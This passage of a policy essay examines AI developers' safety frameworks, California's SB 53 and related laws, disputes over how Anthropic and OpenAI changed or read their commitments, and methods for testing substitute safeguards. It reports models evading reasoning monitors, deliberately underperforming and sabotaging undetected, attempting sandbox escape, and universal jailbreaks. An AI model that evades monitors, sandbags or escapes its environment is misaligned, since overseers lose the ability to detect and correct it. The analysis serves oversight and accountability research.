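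This is a sensible way to avoid repeating expensive tests on a weaker model, but the evidence can be limited. Unlike the flap levers on Boeing's earlier aircraft, a reference model may have been in use for only a few weeks. A simple benchmark may also miss a dangerous ability that outside experts would have found. The code is unclear about whether a model that skipped some steps can become the reference for the next one. If it can, small increases in ability could add up over several releases.

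### California makes the framework enforceable

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. It covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 operations. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" certain subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of weights and the use of recognised standards. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which quotes the word "approaches" from the statute, is meant to help developers satisfy both SB 53 and the EU's code with a single document. SB 53 has no official code or list of safeguards, and leaves the developer to decide how strong its safeguards should be.

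The developer must comply with its framework, so the meaning of any exception clause can become a legal question. If the framework promises two-person devices and allows no exceptions, running the cluster without them is a breach, however good the cages and bag searches are. If it allows equivalent measures, the state's attorney general would have to argue that the cages and bag searches are not equivalent. If it allows temporary deviations that the developer reports later, as version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy does, the developer might comply without any substitute, and the dispute would be about what "temporary" means.

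A clause probably helps only if it is in the document the developer uses to comply with the statute. OpenAI's competitor clause is in its Preparedness Framework, not in the Frontier Governance Framework it uses for legal compliance, so OpenAI may be unable to use the clause as a defence if it breaks a promise in the Frontier Governance Framework. For the same reason, the state may find it harder to enforce a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework.

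A developer can also amend its framework. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 does not require the change to preserve safety, and nobody has to approve the justification. For example, the developer could replace a promise to use two-person devices with a promise to use "adequate controls" and explain that the supplier was late. Even so, the duty to justify changes should make them easier to notice than many of the changes Zhu traced.

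The statute also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. So a developer that publicly claims it complied by using an equivalent measure needs some basis for that claim.

In California, only the attorney general can seek penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation. That is no more than 0.2% of revenue for any company the framework duty covers. In the EU, a company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of €300 million. How well California's penalties deter companies will depend partly on how courts count violations and how much a company fears the publicity of a lawsuit.

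SB 53 gives developers another reason to prefer general standards to lists of measures, because a developer can reduce its legal risk by promising adequate security instead of a specific measure. A watchdog group has already accused OpenAI of violating the law in a dispute over the wording of its framework.

SB 53 lets developers substitute federal rules for one of its requirements, the duty to report critical safety incidents. California's Office of Emergency Services can designate federal rules or guidance whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer that declares it intends to follow the designated standards meets the state's reporting duty by following them, and violates California law if it fails to. This provision does not excuse the developer from following its own framework.

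### New York and federal law

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators first passed would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul and the legislature agreed to replace that version with a text much closer to SB 53. The ban would have applied even if a developer's framework allowed an exception, so the wording of frameworks matters more without it.

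The New York law still differs from California's in some ways. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The law also creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

No federal statute imposes comparable duties. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so it cannot override a state law. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal them either. Developers will have to follow the state laws unless Congress overrides them or a court blocks them.

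### No approval in advance

Neither the AI Act nor the two state laws give a developer a formal way to get its own substitute approved before relying on it. In all three jurisdictions, the main sanctions come after a violation.

| Law | What a departure must satisfy | What the developer must disclose | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, following the code | The objective of the security measure it replaces | Justification in the Model Report, normally by release | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
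| AI Act, not following the code | The duties in Article 55 | Measures and reasons; no date in Article 55 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| SB 53 | The developer's own framework, including its exceptions | Material changes to the framework, with a justification, within 30 days | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Largely as in California | Largely as in California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

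The EU comes closest to advance approval. The AI Office encourages companies to cooperate informally while they train their models, and in 2025 it asked those expecting difficulties to explain how and when they would comply. Its staff could warn a company that a substitute looked weak. But the guidelines do not require staff to answer by a deadline, and a company cannot rely on an informal reply as an airline relies on a written AMOC.

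Lawmakers have been more willing to approve one set of rules as a substitute for another, as in California's clause on federal incident reporting. The EU's 2026 amending regulation similarly lets the Commission limit certain AI Act requirements for products such as medical devices if other EU product laws protect people equally well. In both cases a public body compares the rules once, and every company covered by its decision can rely on the result.

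A developer that does not need permission can act faster, which matters if it has to replace a failing safeguard overnight. But if it misjudges the substitute, it exposes other people to danger before the authorities have examined the substitute, and fining the developer afterward would not recover stolen model weights. The authorities could still intervene in time if they learned of a weak substitute before anyone exploited it, but under SB 53 a developer whose framework already allows the substitute may not have to tell them.

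## What have AI developers done when their own rules became hard to meet?

AI developers usually decide what to do when one of their own rules becomes hard to meet, because no law requires them to get a substitute measure approved in advance. Anthropic and OpenAI each did this twice between May 2025 and September 2026, and both published enough for outsiders to compare their actions with their rules.

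### Anthropic narrows its security standard

The ASL-3 security standard required Anthropic to be highly protected against most people who might try to steal a model's weights, including criminal hackers, terrorist groups and its own employees. At first, the only insiders the standard explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a skilled engineer secretly working for a foreign intelligence service. On 14 May 2025, in version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic extended the exclusion to all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" insiders.

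Anthropic defined "sophisticated" by access to systems that process model weights, not by skill, so the term covers a junior researcher with that access but not a skilled hacker in the sales department who lacks it. The policy did not state how many Anthropic employees had such access.

Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it deployed under the ASL-3 standards. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had begun preparing for the standards before any model needed them. Its non-binding plans from October 2024 had included requiring more than one person to authorise access to the weights, much like the two-person device. After the amendment, Anthropic could still use such controls but no longer had to show that they would stop an employee with access.

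Anthropic gave a reason for each of the two dangers that called for the standard. The first danger was that people with basic training might use a model to make weapons. Anthropic thought the serious risk came from many people getting an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats a model's safeguards on almost any question. It considered the number of employees who could steal the weights too small to matter much. The second danger was a model that could do a junior researcher's job. Anthropic was mainly worried that such a model would sabotage the company's work from inside, which it could do without being stolen.

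The first argument is weaker than it looks, because a single thief could publish the weights and let many others misuse the model. The risk therefore depends on the chance that at least one employee would steal them. If 200 employees had access and each had a one in 10,000 chance of stealing the weights each year, the annual chance of a theft would be about 2%. The second argument leaves out what a careless or hostile company could do with a stolen model that speeds up AI research.

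Outside critics suspected from the timing that Anthropic's security met the new standard but not the old one. They also pointed out that criminal hackers, whom the new standard still covered, often break in by taking over an employee's account, so a company that is weak against its own staff may be weak against hackers too. The timing is suggestive but does not prove that Anthropic would have failed the old standard, because a company is also most likely to discover that a rule is too broad when it prepares to apply it for the first time. Outsiders could not tell which explanation was right because they could not see how Anthropic's security compared with the old wording.

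Anthropic made this change by amendment and published its reasons with a marked-up copy of the text. But on its web page, Anthropic called it a "minor revision" to a footnote. That understates the change, which removed everyone with access to the weights from the list of people who might steal them.

Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* criticised the same release over Anthropic's older promise to define its tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. Anthropic dropped the promise in version 2.1 of its policy, in March 2025, because it thought the promise added needless complexity, though it defined some thresholds beyond ASL-3 in the same version. The summary of that version on Anthropic's web page does not mention the dropped promise, so readers had to find it in the policy's change log or marked-up copy.

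### OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the company's first model to reach the High level for cybersecurity, according to Fortune (2026). In the safety report published with the model, however, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold but was treating it as High anyway.

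OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for several protections when a model is rated High for cybersecurity. These include safeguards against misalignment, meant to catch a model that deceives its developers, hides its abilities or sabotages their work. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a High-rated model without these safeguards. Nolan (2026) covered the allegation and OpenAI's reply in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

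OpenAI replied that it did not need the safeguards, and did not claim to have them in place. It said the framework required them only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had used the safety report to clarify what it meant.

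OpenAI's reading makes some sense. A model that can break into computers but loses track of its task after an hour has less opportunity to do harm unsupervised than one that can work all weekend. But the company settled the ambiguity in the document announcing the release, when it already knew which reading its model would satisfy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not think the text was ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that even if it was, OpenAI should have clarified it first.

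OpenAI's measurement of long-range autonomy is also doubtful. The company admitted that it had no definitive way to assess this ability and relied on substitute tests, which its internal safety advisory group reviewed. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the world in completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI treated its uncertainty about the model's hacking ability as a reason to apply safeguards, but it did not treat its uncertainty about the model's autonomy the same way.

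OpenAI either complied with its framework, as it maintains, or removed a requirement by reinterpreting the text, as its critics maintain. The company could have avoided the dispute by amending the framework before the release and publishing its reasons, which is all that California's SB 53 would have required. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little.

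No official finding was reported in the months that followed. In February, the California attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. Nolan (2026) returned to the dispute in July, in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…*, but reported no decision by the state.

By then OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, in which two of its other models reportedly worked on their own for days. Johnston argued that these models clearly had long-range autonomy, so the misalignment safeguards must now apply even on OpenAI's reading. The incident shows how quickly a safeguard can become overdue when it depends on a hard-to-measure ability, though it does not show that OpenAI misjudged GPT-5.3-Codex, which was not involved.

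### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic had described its policy since 2023 as a public promise not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. GovAI and many others took this to mean that the company would pause if its safeguards were not ready. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of the policy, which omits the promise. The board and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, approved it unanimously, according to a TIME report that Slashdot relayed.

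Anthropic mainly argued that pausing alone could leave the least careful developers in front. In its announcement, it added that its thresholds had been much harder to apply than it expected. Its models could pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but those tests did not prove that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but such uncertain evidence was unlikely to persuade them.

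Anthropic also doubted that it could meet its higher standards alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic had left its standards for later levels largely undefined. It considered filling them in with requirements that were easy to meet, but decided that this would undermine the spirit of the policy and chose to amend the policy openly instead.

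The old policy's competitor clause was meant for the situation Anthropic feared, in which it would pause while others went ahead without strong protections. In version 3.0, Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen". It therefore had little basis for using the clause, and changed the rule in anticipation.

One requirement was much closer to taking effect. Version 2.2 set a threshold at the point where a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Once a model crossed it, the company had to write a case explaining how it had reduced the risk from misaligned models to an acceptable level. If Anthropic could not show that a model was below the threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it. On 10 February, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, but admitted that this was becoming harder to show and depended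 on judgements that were "more subjective than we would like". Version 3.0 removed the threshold two weeks later.

When Anthropic released the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later model that was clearly more capable. It published the report for Opus 4.6 on the same day as its announcement. This was the closest either company came to an equivalent substitute, because the report covered much of what the required case would have covered and Anthropic wrote it before settling whether the model had crossed the threshold. Version 3.0 made regular risk reports permanent but did not require them to conclude that the risk is acceptable.

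Many people saw the new version as a retreat. Futurism described the promise as Anthropic's core safety commitment and suggested that the company might be becoming more like its rivals. GovAI reported that some people had lost trust in Anthropic's commitments because the company had let them believe the promise was binding. GovAI itself was less troubled, partly because it had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. It also faulted the old rule for giving Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could force the company to adopt very expensive safeguards or pause.

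A member of Anthropic's board wrote that the new policy was more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast", Semafor reported. The phrase refers to Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens when he heard them sing. The comparison makes the old policy sound more binding than it was, since Anthropic's board could always have voted to amend it.

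The change did not remove any safeguard that Anthropic was already using, and the company can still choose to pause, as it did in November 2026. But if it decides not to pause, outsiders can no longer hold it to a promise to do so.

### OpenAI's first Critical model

OpenAI's rule for the Critical level was the strictest of the four. It required the company to "halt further development" until it had specified a Critical standard. In cybersecurity, a model reaches this level if, without human help, it can either find unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

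After the Hugging Face incident in July 2026, several critics argued that OpenAI had already reached this point. Calvin asked whether the company would have safeguards that met a Critical standard before going any further. Johnston thought the models met the Critical threshold on a plain reading, but he conceded that the flaws they had used might not cover "all severity levels". That uncertainty affects only the first test for Critical. The break-in could have met the second test if Hugging Face counted as a well-protected target. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the rating and said it was conducting a review.

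The question came up again within two weeks because of a different model, Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and the company's later announcements describe the following sequence of events.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the July incident | Paused some advanced training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls |
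| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and paused work on Astra that did not meet new security controls |
| 18 August | Described new security and monitoring requirements; its largest planned training run was still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Designated Astra as Critical and described what safeguards for such a model must achieve |
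| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

None of these announcements includes a document that OpenAI calls a Critical standard. The closest thing to one that it published before the restart is the set of requirements it described on 18 August. They included stronger isolation for programs that run model-written code, and networks arranged so that a single break-in would not give access to the internet. OpenAI applied its strictest level of security to Astra. But it presented these measures as examples, and did not specify which attacks they had to withstand or how reliably.

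On 1 September, OpenAI came closer to stating a standard when it said that safeguards for a model like Astra had to robustly prevent malicious users from using it to develop new attacks on critical systems, and had to detect and contain harmful actions that the model took on its own. A standard could be built around these goals, but OpenAI published them four days after restarting the large run.

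The framework required OpenAI to specify a standard but not to publish it, so the company may have had a fuller one internally. OpenAI reported that it restarted the run only after its new safety and security requirements were in place. If those requirements amounted to a Critical standard, OpenAI met the framework's condition before restarting. It did not publicly say that they amounted to one, and in late September it was still working on a framework for its new practices.

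Whether OpenAI broke its rule also depends on when the rule began to apply. If it applied only from the formal designation on 1 September, OpenAI could argue that its new requirements already existed by then and that it had nothing left to halt. If it applied from 7 August, when OpenAI could no longer rule out the Critical level, the company should have stopped developing Astra altogether, but it stopped only part of the work. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) supports the earlier date. It reported that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards, and that its framework required this, although the framework's word was "halt".

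OpenAI had a good reason not to halt everything, because a company that stopped all work on a dangerous model would have trouble learning how to make it safer. It used the smaller training runs to study how the model behaved and to check that its safeguards worked, and it moved safety research to the new secure systems first. OpenAI still slowed down, and it described the cost and the delays to its research as great. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

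Before releasing Astra, OpenAI concluded that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports a weakness in one of them. The company's monitors read the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, and Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too.

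OpenAI replied that monitoring is only a second layer of protection and that Astra is less inclined to misbehave than the earlier model. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often. That is encouraging, but fewer flags are weaker evidence of good behaviour when the model is also better at avoiding them. But OpenAI's finding that Astra could evade monitors came largely from tests in which it was told to, so the two results may not conflict.

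OpenAI's actions in August are best described as an interim measure. It continued some work under stricter controls while it prepared the rest, although its framework had no clause that allowed this. Its actions count as compliance only if "halt further development" is reinterpreted to permit smaller training runs. OpenAI also announced that it would revise the framework, so an amendment may eventually settle what "halt" means.

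### Did either company use a formal exception?

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI published anything showing that it used a formal exception in these cases. The evidence that they used none is strongest for the clauses about competitors. OpenAI must publicly acknowledge using its clause, and it made no such acknowledgment. Anthropic had promised to acknowledge the overall risk from AI if it used its clause, but it rewrote the policy instead.

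It is less clear whether Anthropic used its clause on interim measures. The company was not clearly required to disclose a plan for such measures, so it could have relied on the clause for a few days in May 2025 without outsiders knowing. Even so, it adopted a narrower standard for the long term.

Anthropic's version 2.2 also had a procedure for unclear wording. The company would follow the judgement of its chief executive or Responsible Scaling Officer and try to clarify the text in the next update. OpenAI handled the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex similarly, by announcing its reading in a safety report. This kind of procedure settles which reading a company will follow without testing whether it is as safe as the other.

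Anthropic's interim measures and OpenAI's competitor clause were unattractive exceptions because both came with strict conditions. Developers could amend their rules without meeting those conditions, and could reinterpret them without writing new text. A developer has a reason to amend its rules if it sets a strict test for exceptions but none for amendments.

The companies also differed in when they explained their rules to the public. Anthropic rewrote its pause commitment before it had to decide whether to keep it, so critics could argue about the new rule in general terms. It narrowed its security standard eight days before first applying it, and OpenAI explained its reading of the misalignment rule on the day it released the model. With Astra, the large run had already restarted when OpenAI described what Critical safeguards had to achieve. Later explanations made it harder for outsiders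 to tell whether a company had followed a rule or fitted the rule to a decision it had already made.

These cases are not a fair sample of how developers treat their rules, because a company that meets a difficult requirement on time attracts little attention. Anthropic credits its policy with making it build better filters for dangerous biological questions, and the ASL-3 safeguards that critics accused it of weakening were still a large improvement on what it had before.

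A developer can also admit a breach, as Anthropic did in October 2024 when it listed four ways in which it had fallen short of the letter of its first policy. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left some basic techniques out of others. It judged that none of this had added much risk, and explained what it would change. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six. The admission was easy because little was at stake, but it let outsiders see the old rule, the breach and the new rule together.

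OpenAI could have done something similar in August 2026 by stating that its framework called for a halt, that it needed to continue certain small training runs to test its safeguards, and that stricter controls would apply until a given date. Its stated reasons for continuing were good enough that such an exception would probably have been easy to defend.

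## How can a developer show that a substitute safeguard is good enough?

To claim that a substitute is as safe as the original safeguard, a developer has to compare the two. It has to state the threat the original safeguard addressed and estimate how much protection that safeguard gave. It then has to estimate the substitute's protection against the same threat, account for any risks that only the substitute creates, and work out how uncertain the result is. OpenAI would therefore have found it much harder to claim that its stricter controls on training were as safe as a complete halt than to justify a temporary exception.

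It helps to start with the original safeguard, because a developer that starts with the substitute may compare the two on the threats the substitute handles best. In the cluster example, it might praise the slow connection for stopping foreign hackers and overlook the threat from employees. The developer should also decide before testing how much worse than the original the substitute may be, if at all, so that it cannot choose a margin to fit the results.

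### A filter replaced by vetting and monitoring

Suppose a developer's model can help people with little training make a biological weapon. A strict filter blocks dangerous answers for everyone, including vaccine researchers who need them. The developer proposes to remove the filter and let only vetted scientists use the model for biology, while a monitoring system checks their conversations and closes suspicious accounts. OpenAI does something similar in cybersecurity. *GPT‑6 Cyber*, which introduced a model for security research in November 2026, describes giving trusted defenders access while monitoring for misuse. The numbers in the biology example are invented.

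Suppose 1,000 people a year try to get the model's help with a weapon. An attempt succeeds if the person gets usable answers to most of a fixed list of dangerous questions. The developer has to use the same definition for both the filter and account closure, because someone who gets past a filter may get only one useful answer, while someone with an unfiltered account can keep asking until the account is closed. If the filter stops 98% of attempts, 20 succeed.

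Vetting turns away 90% of the same people, which leaves 100 with accounts. Monitoring stops 85% of those in time, so 15 succeed. But the substitute creates a new risk, because a stolen account now gives the thief an unfiltered model. If 20 other people steal accounts for this purpose and monitoring also misses 15% of them, three more succeed. The total is 18, slightly fewer than with the filter.

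This calculation assumes that people who get past the vetting are no better than anyone else at avoiding monitoring. They probably are better, because a person careful enough to deceive the vetting staff is likely to be careful in conversation too. If monitoring misses 40% of the people who get in, 48 succeed, more than twice as many as with the filter.

| Safeguard | Assumption | Calculation | Expected successes a year |
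|---|---|---|---|
| Strict filter | Misses 2% | 1,000 × 2% | 20 |
| Vetting and monitoring | Layers fail independently | (100 + 20) × 15% | 18 |
| Vetting and monitoring | Layers partly fail together | (100 + 20) × 40% | 48 |
| Vetting and monitoring | Monitoring misses everyone who gets in | (100 + 20) × 100% | 120 |

The developer could easily overlook this if it tested the monitoring on people who had not had to pass the vetting. Monitoring that misses 15% of all 1,000 people misses 150, which could include all 100 who would get through the vetting. The developer should therefore test the whole system, or test the monitoring with people who have already beaten the vetting. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the company's safeguards as "defense in depth" from research to release. The same caution applies to them, because several layers are much better than one only if they tend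 to fail for different reasons.

Even if the layers fail independently, the developer has not yet shown that the substitute is equivalent to the filter. With 120 people getting in, it becomes worse once monitoring misses more than one in six, or about 17%. Suppose the estimate of 15% came from a trial in which 15 of 100 testers escaped detection. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 23%, or 11 to 28 successes a year. The developer would need well over 1,000 testers to show that a measured rate of 15% was really below 17%.

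### When a test finds no failures

A safeguard that never fails in testing may still fail in use, but the test results let a developer estimate an upper limit on its failure rate. If the safeguard fails with probability p in each test, and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)^n. At 95% confidence, the developer can rule out any value of p that makes this chance smaller than 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives an upper limit on p of approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

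300 tests without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 1%. For the filter in the example, a 1% failure rate would still mean ten successes a year. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000, the developer would need about 30,000 tests without a failure. These limits apply only under the test conditions, which was the weakness in Boeing's estimate for the 787's batteries.

Attackers also break the assumption that the tests are independent, because they can study earlier failures, try something else and tell other people what worked. If a developer runs 300 tests based on tricks it already knows, it learns very little about a new one, which might work on nearly every question.

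The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber question OpenAI had supplied, according to dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports* adds that the work took six hours and that a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying OpenAI's fix. A safeguard that almost never fails can therefore begin to fail almost every time within hours, and an average failure rate would not accurately describe it before or after the change.

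This also changes the comparison in the example. If somebody published a reliable way around the filter and all 1,000 people used it, there would be 1,000 successes instead of 20. A reliable way around the monitoring would lead to 120, because the vetting would still keep most people out. A developer should therefore compare the two safeguards in normal operation and after the most important part of each has failed, since the substitute might be slightly worse in normal operation but far better after such a failure.

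### Measuring the effort an attack takes

Testers can measure how long it takes to get past a safeguard, rather than count its failures. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) uses this measure to argue that a hypothetical developer's safeguards keep risk below a set threshold. The paper describes a method and doesn't report results for a real model.

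A developer can follow the five steps recommended in AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. It states what its safeguards must prevent and which attackers it is considering, describes the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. AISI wants third parties to gather or check the evidence, and it sees value in publishing the final justification, with redactions if necessary. The steps don't set a passing standard, but a developer can use them for a substitution by holding the old and new safeguards to the same written requirement.

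In the example by Clymer and colleagues, experts first write a set of requests that represents what an attacker would need. A red team, people paid to get past the safeguards, then tries to get the model to answer them. The developer records how many requests each member has fulfilled after a given amount of time, and scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the unprotected model's answer. Red team members should be more skilled than the attackers of concern, who are novices with less than $30,000 here. They earn large sums for succeeding and own no shares in the company, so they have no reason to hold back.

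The developer can test some safeguards separately. For example, closing testers' accounts would keep interrupting their work, so the developer instead tells them when it would have closed an account and adds the time needed to get a new one, as measured by another team. This is practical, but it could miss the problem in the vetting example. If the people who are best at defeating filters are also best at getting new accounts, combining the two measurements will make the safeguards look stronger than they are.

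The next step converts time into risk:

Risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here, a is the expected number of attempts a year, and D is the expected damage if one succeeds. The function f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance that an attacker who spends time t will succeed. The integral averages the chance of success over patient and impatient attackers. Safeguards lower this average by making each stage take longer. If an attacker could reach a certain chance of success after 10 days with an unprotected model, and getting past the safeguards takes another 20 days, the attacker reaches that chance only on day 30, by which time many will have given up. The developer then subtracts the risk that would exist without the model to get the risk the model adds.

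A developer that wants to replace a safeguard could do this calculation twice, once with each safeguard, and divide one result by the other. Both results are multiplied by the number of attempts and the damage from a success, which are very hard to estimate, but these cancel out if the substitute changes neither. The developer may then be able to show that the substitute is as good as the original without knowing exactly how dangerous the model is. Because the comparison leaves out that danger, it would not show that either safeguard is good enough.

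Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their model's assumptions are false, such as that attempts are independent and that a fixed number occur each year, but they think a developer can choose values that err on the side of caution. They also simulate what would happen if a universal jailbreak suddenly defeated every safeguard. With their example values, risk takes three months to pass the threshold, because attackers still need time to carry out their plans. A developer that always responded within a month would have time to repair the safeguards or restrict access.

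That result depends on the values they chose and on the assumption that a public jailbreak does not lead more people to try, which is doubtful because news of a jailbreak might attract many. They describe the model as a toy with highly uncertain inputs, and they warn that this kind of safety case is hard to make when an attacker needs only a few answers or could cause harm within days. They also want the red team to keep working after release, so a developer using their method could not treat approval of a substitute as permanent.

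Some substitutes call for a different kind of evidence. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, distinguishes safety cases that rely on a model's lack of dangerous abilities from those that rely on measures to control a capable model. If a developer replaced its filter by sending biology questions to a weaker model, it would need to show that the weaker model cannot help attackers, rather than that attackers cannot get past the filter. This is simpler to show if the tests of that model's abilities are sound.

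### What Astra's test results show

OpenAI reported on 1 September 2026 that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests not refused fell from 41% to 8.5%, a drop of almost four-fifths. This is good evidence that Astra refuses the kinds of requests tested much more reliably than Sol.

An attacker can try again after a refusal, so a 91.5% refusal rate does not mean that 91.5% of attackers would fail. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would give about a 59% chance of at least one success. The real chance could be lower, because Astra may refuse some requests however often someone repeats them, or higher, because attackers learn from their failures. The 91.5% also covers only the model's own refusals. OpenAI's separate classifiers and account monitoring might stop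 some of the requests that Astra answers.

A failure may also do more harm with Astra than with Sol, because Astra is better at hacking. Failures in the tests became about five times rarer, but if Astra's help in each failure were ten times as dangerous, the expected harm from the same requests would double. A developer replacing one safeguard with another on the same model could ignore this, but OpenAI changed the model and its safeguards together.

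A developer proposing a substitute would also need to test whether old weaknesses have returned and look for new ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports static jailbreak tests separately from those that run over several turns of conversation. A static test uses a fixed set of requests, which makes it easy to compare two models but leaves out attacks that people invent later. OpenAI also repeated the jailbreaks it had found in earlier rounds and used automated attackers to look for new ones.

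OpenAI also tested whether the models would attack other systems on their own. It gave them very hard hacking tasks in a simulated environment where they could cheat by breaking into the surrounding security systems. OpenAI reports that, without the usual safeguards, Sol tried to do this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. That is a large improvement, but under the 3/n limit, Astra's true rate could still have been as high as 3% if OpenAI had run, for example, 100 such tests. The rate could be higher still in real work if Astra had recognised the tests and behaved better as a result.

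In November, Kovacs (2026) reported in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* that Astra had underperformed on safety research tasks and that OpenAI's monitors had mostly missed it. A developer that used such a model to attack its own filter might mistake poor attacks for a strong filter. It might also wrongly conclude that a model was too weak to be dangerous.

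In 2025 Clymer and colleagues could reasonably argue that models did not seem able to fake good behaviour well enough to pass safety testing. That argument is now much weaker. They also thought a model was unlikely to have a hidden goal of helping novices cause large-scale harm, and the findings about Astra do not contradict this. But a developer offering monitoring as a substitute can no longer assume that a monitor that worked on one model will work on the next. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared less than eleven weeks after Astra's, so a developer may have to repeat these tests several times a year.

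### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

In its September 2026 guidelines, OpenAI explained how it wants to build safety cases for its training runs. According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 (Bu) on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the team has to show that its training data and scoring do not reward cheating, that the model cannot escape its isolated environment, and that monitoring can catch known kinds of misbehaviour. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

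Another employee then looks for holes in the argument, independently assesses the risk, and writes a dissent report, to which the training team has to respond. Senior leaders review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. OpenAI should have a plan ready to pause every affected run if someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the argument, such as a new security flaw.

The dissent report would be especially useful for a proposed substitute, because it makes one person responsible for finding unsupported assumptions like the one that every reviewer of the 787's batteries missed. But a dissent report works only if employees feel free to criticise. In October OpenAI fired Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme, and two other safety researchers. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that communications about their firing had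 made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI told reporters that the firings were not about safety concerns or speaking out, according to the Associated Press.

OpenAI acknowledges that AI safety cases will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. It attributes this to the "emergent complexity" of each new level of capability, meaning that more capable models can behave in ways that nobody designed or expected. This is a good reason for caution about a model's behaviour. Developers also usually replace a model before it has a service record like that of Boeing's flap levers.

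Developers have less excuse for poor evidence about ordinary security. Locks, network limits and two-person approval are no harder to understand when the file they protect contains a more capable model. Attackers may try harder to steal that file, but security teams in other industries already test such controls against determined thieves. The developer in the cluster example could hire people to try to carry a disk past the guard during a busy shift change, and measure whether the connection ever exceeds one megabit per second.

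### Safeguards with no common measure

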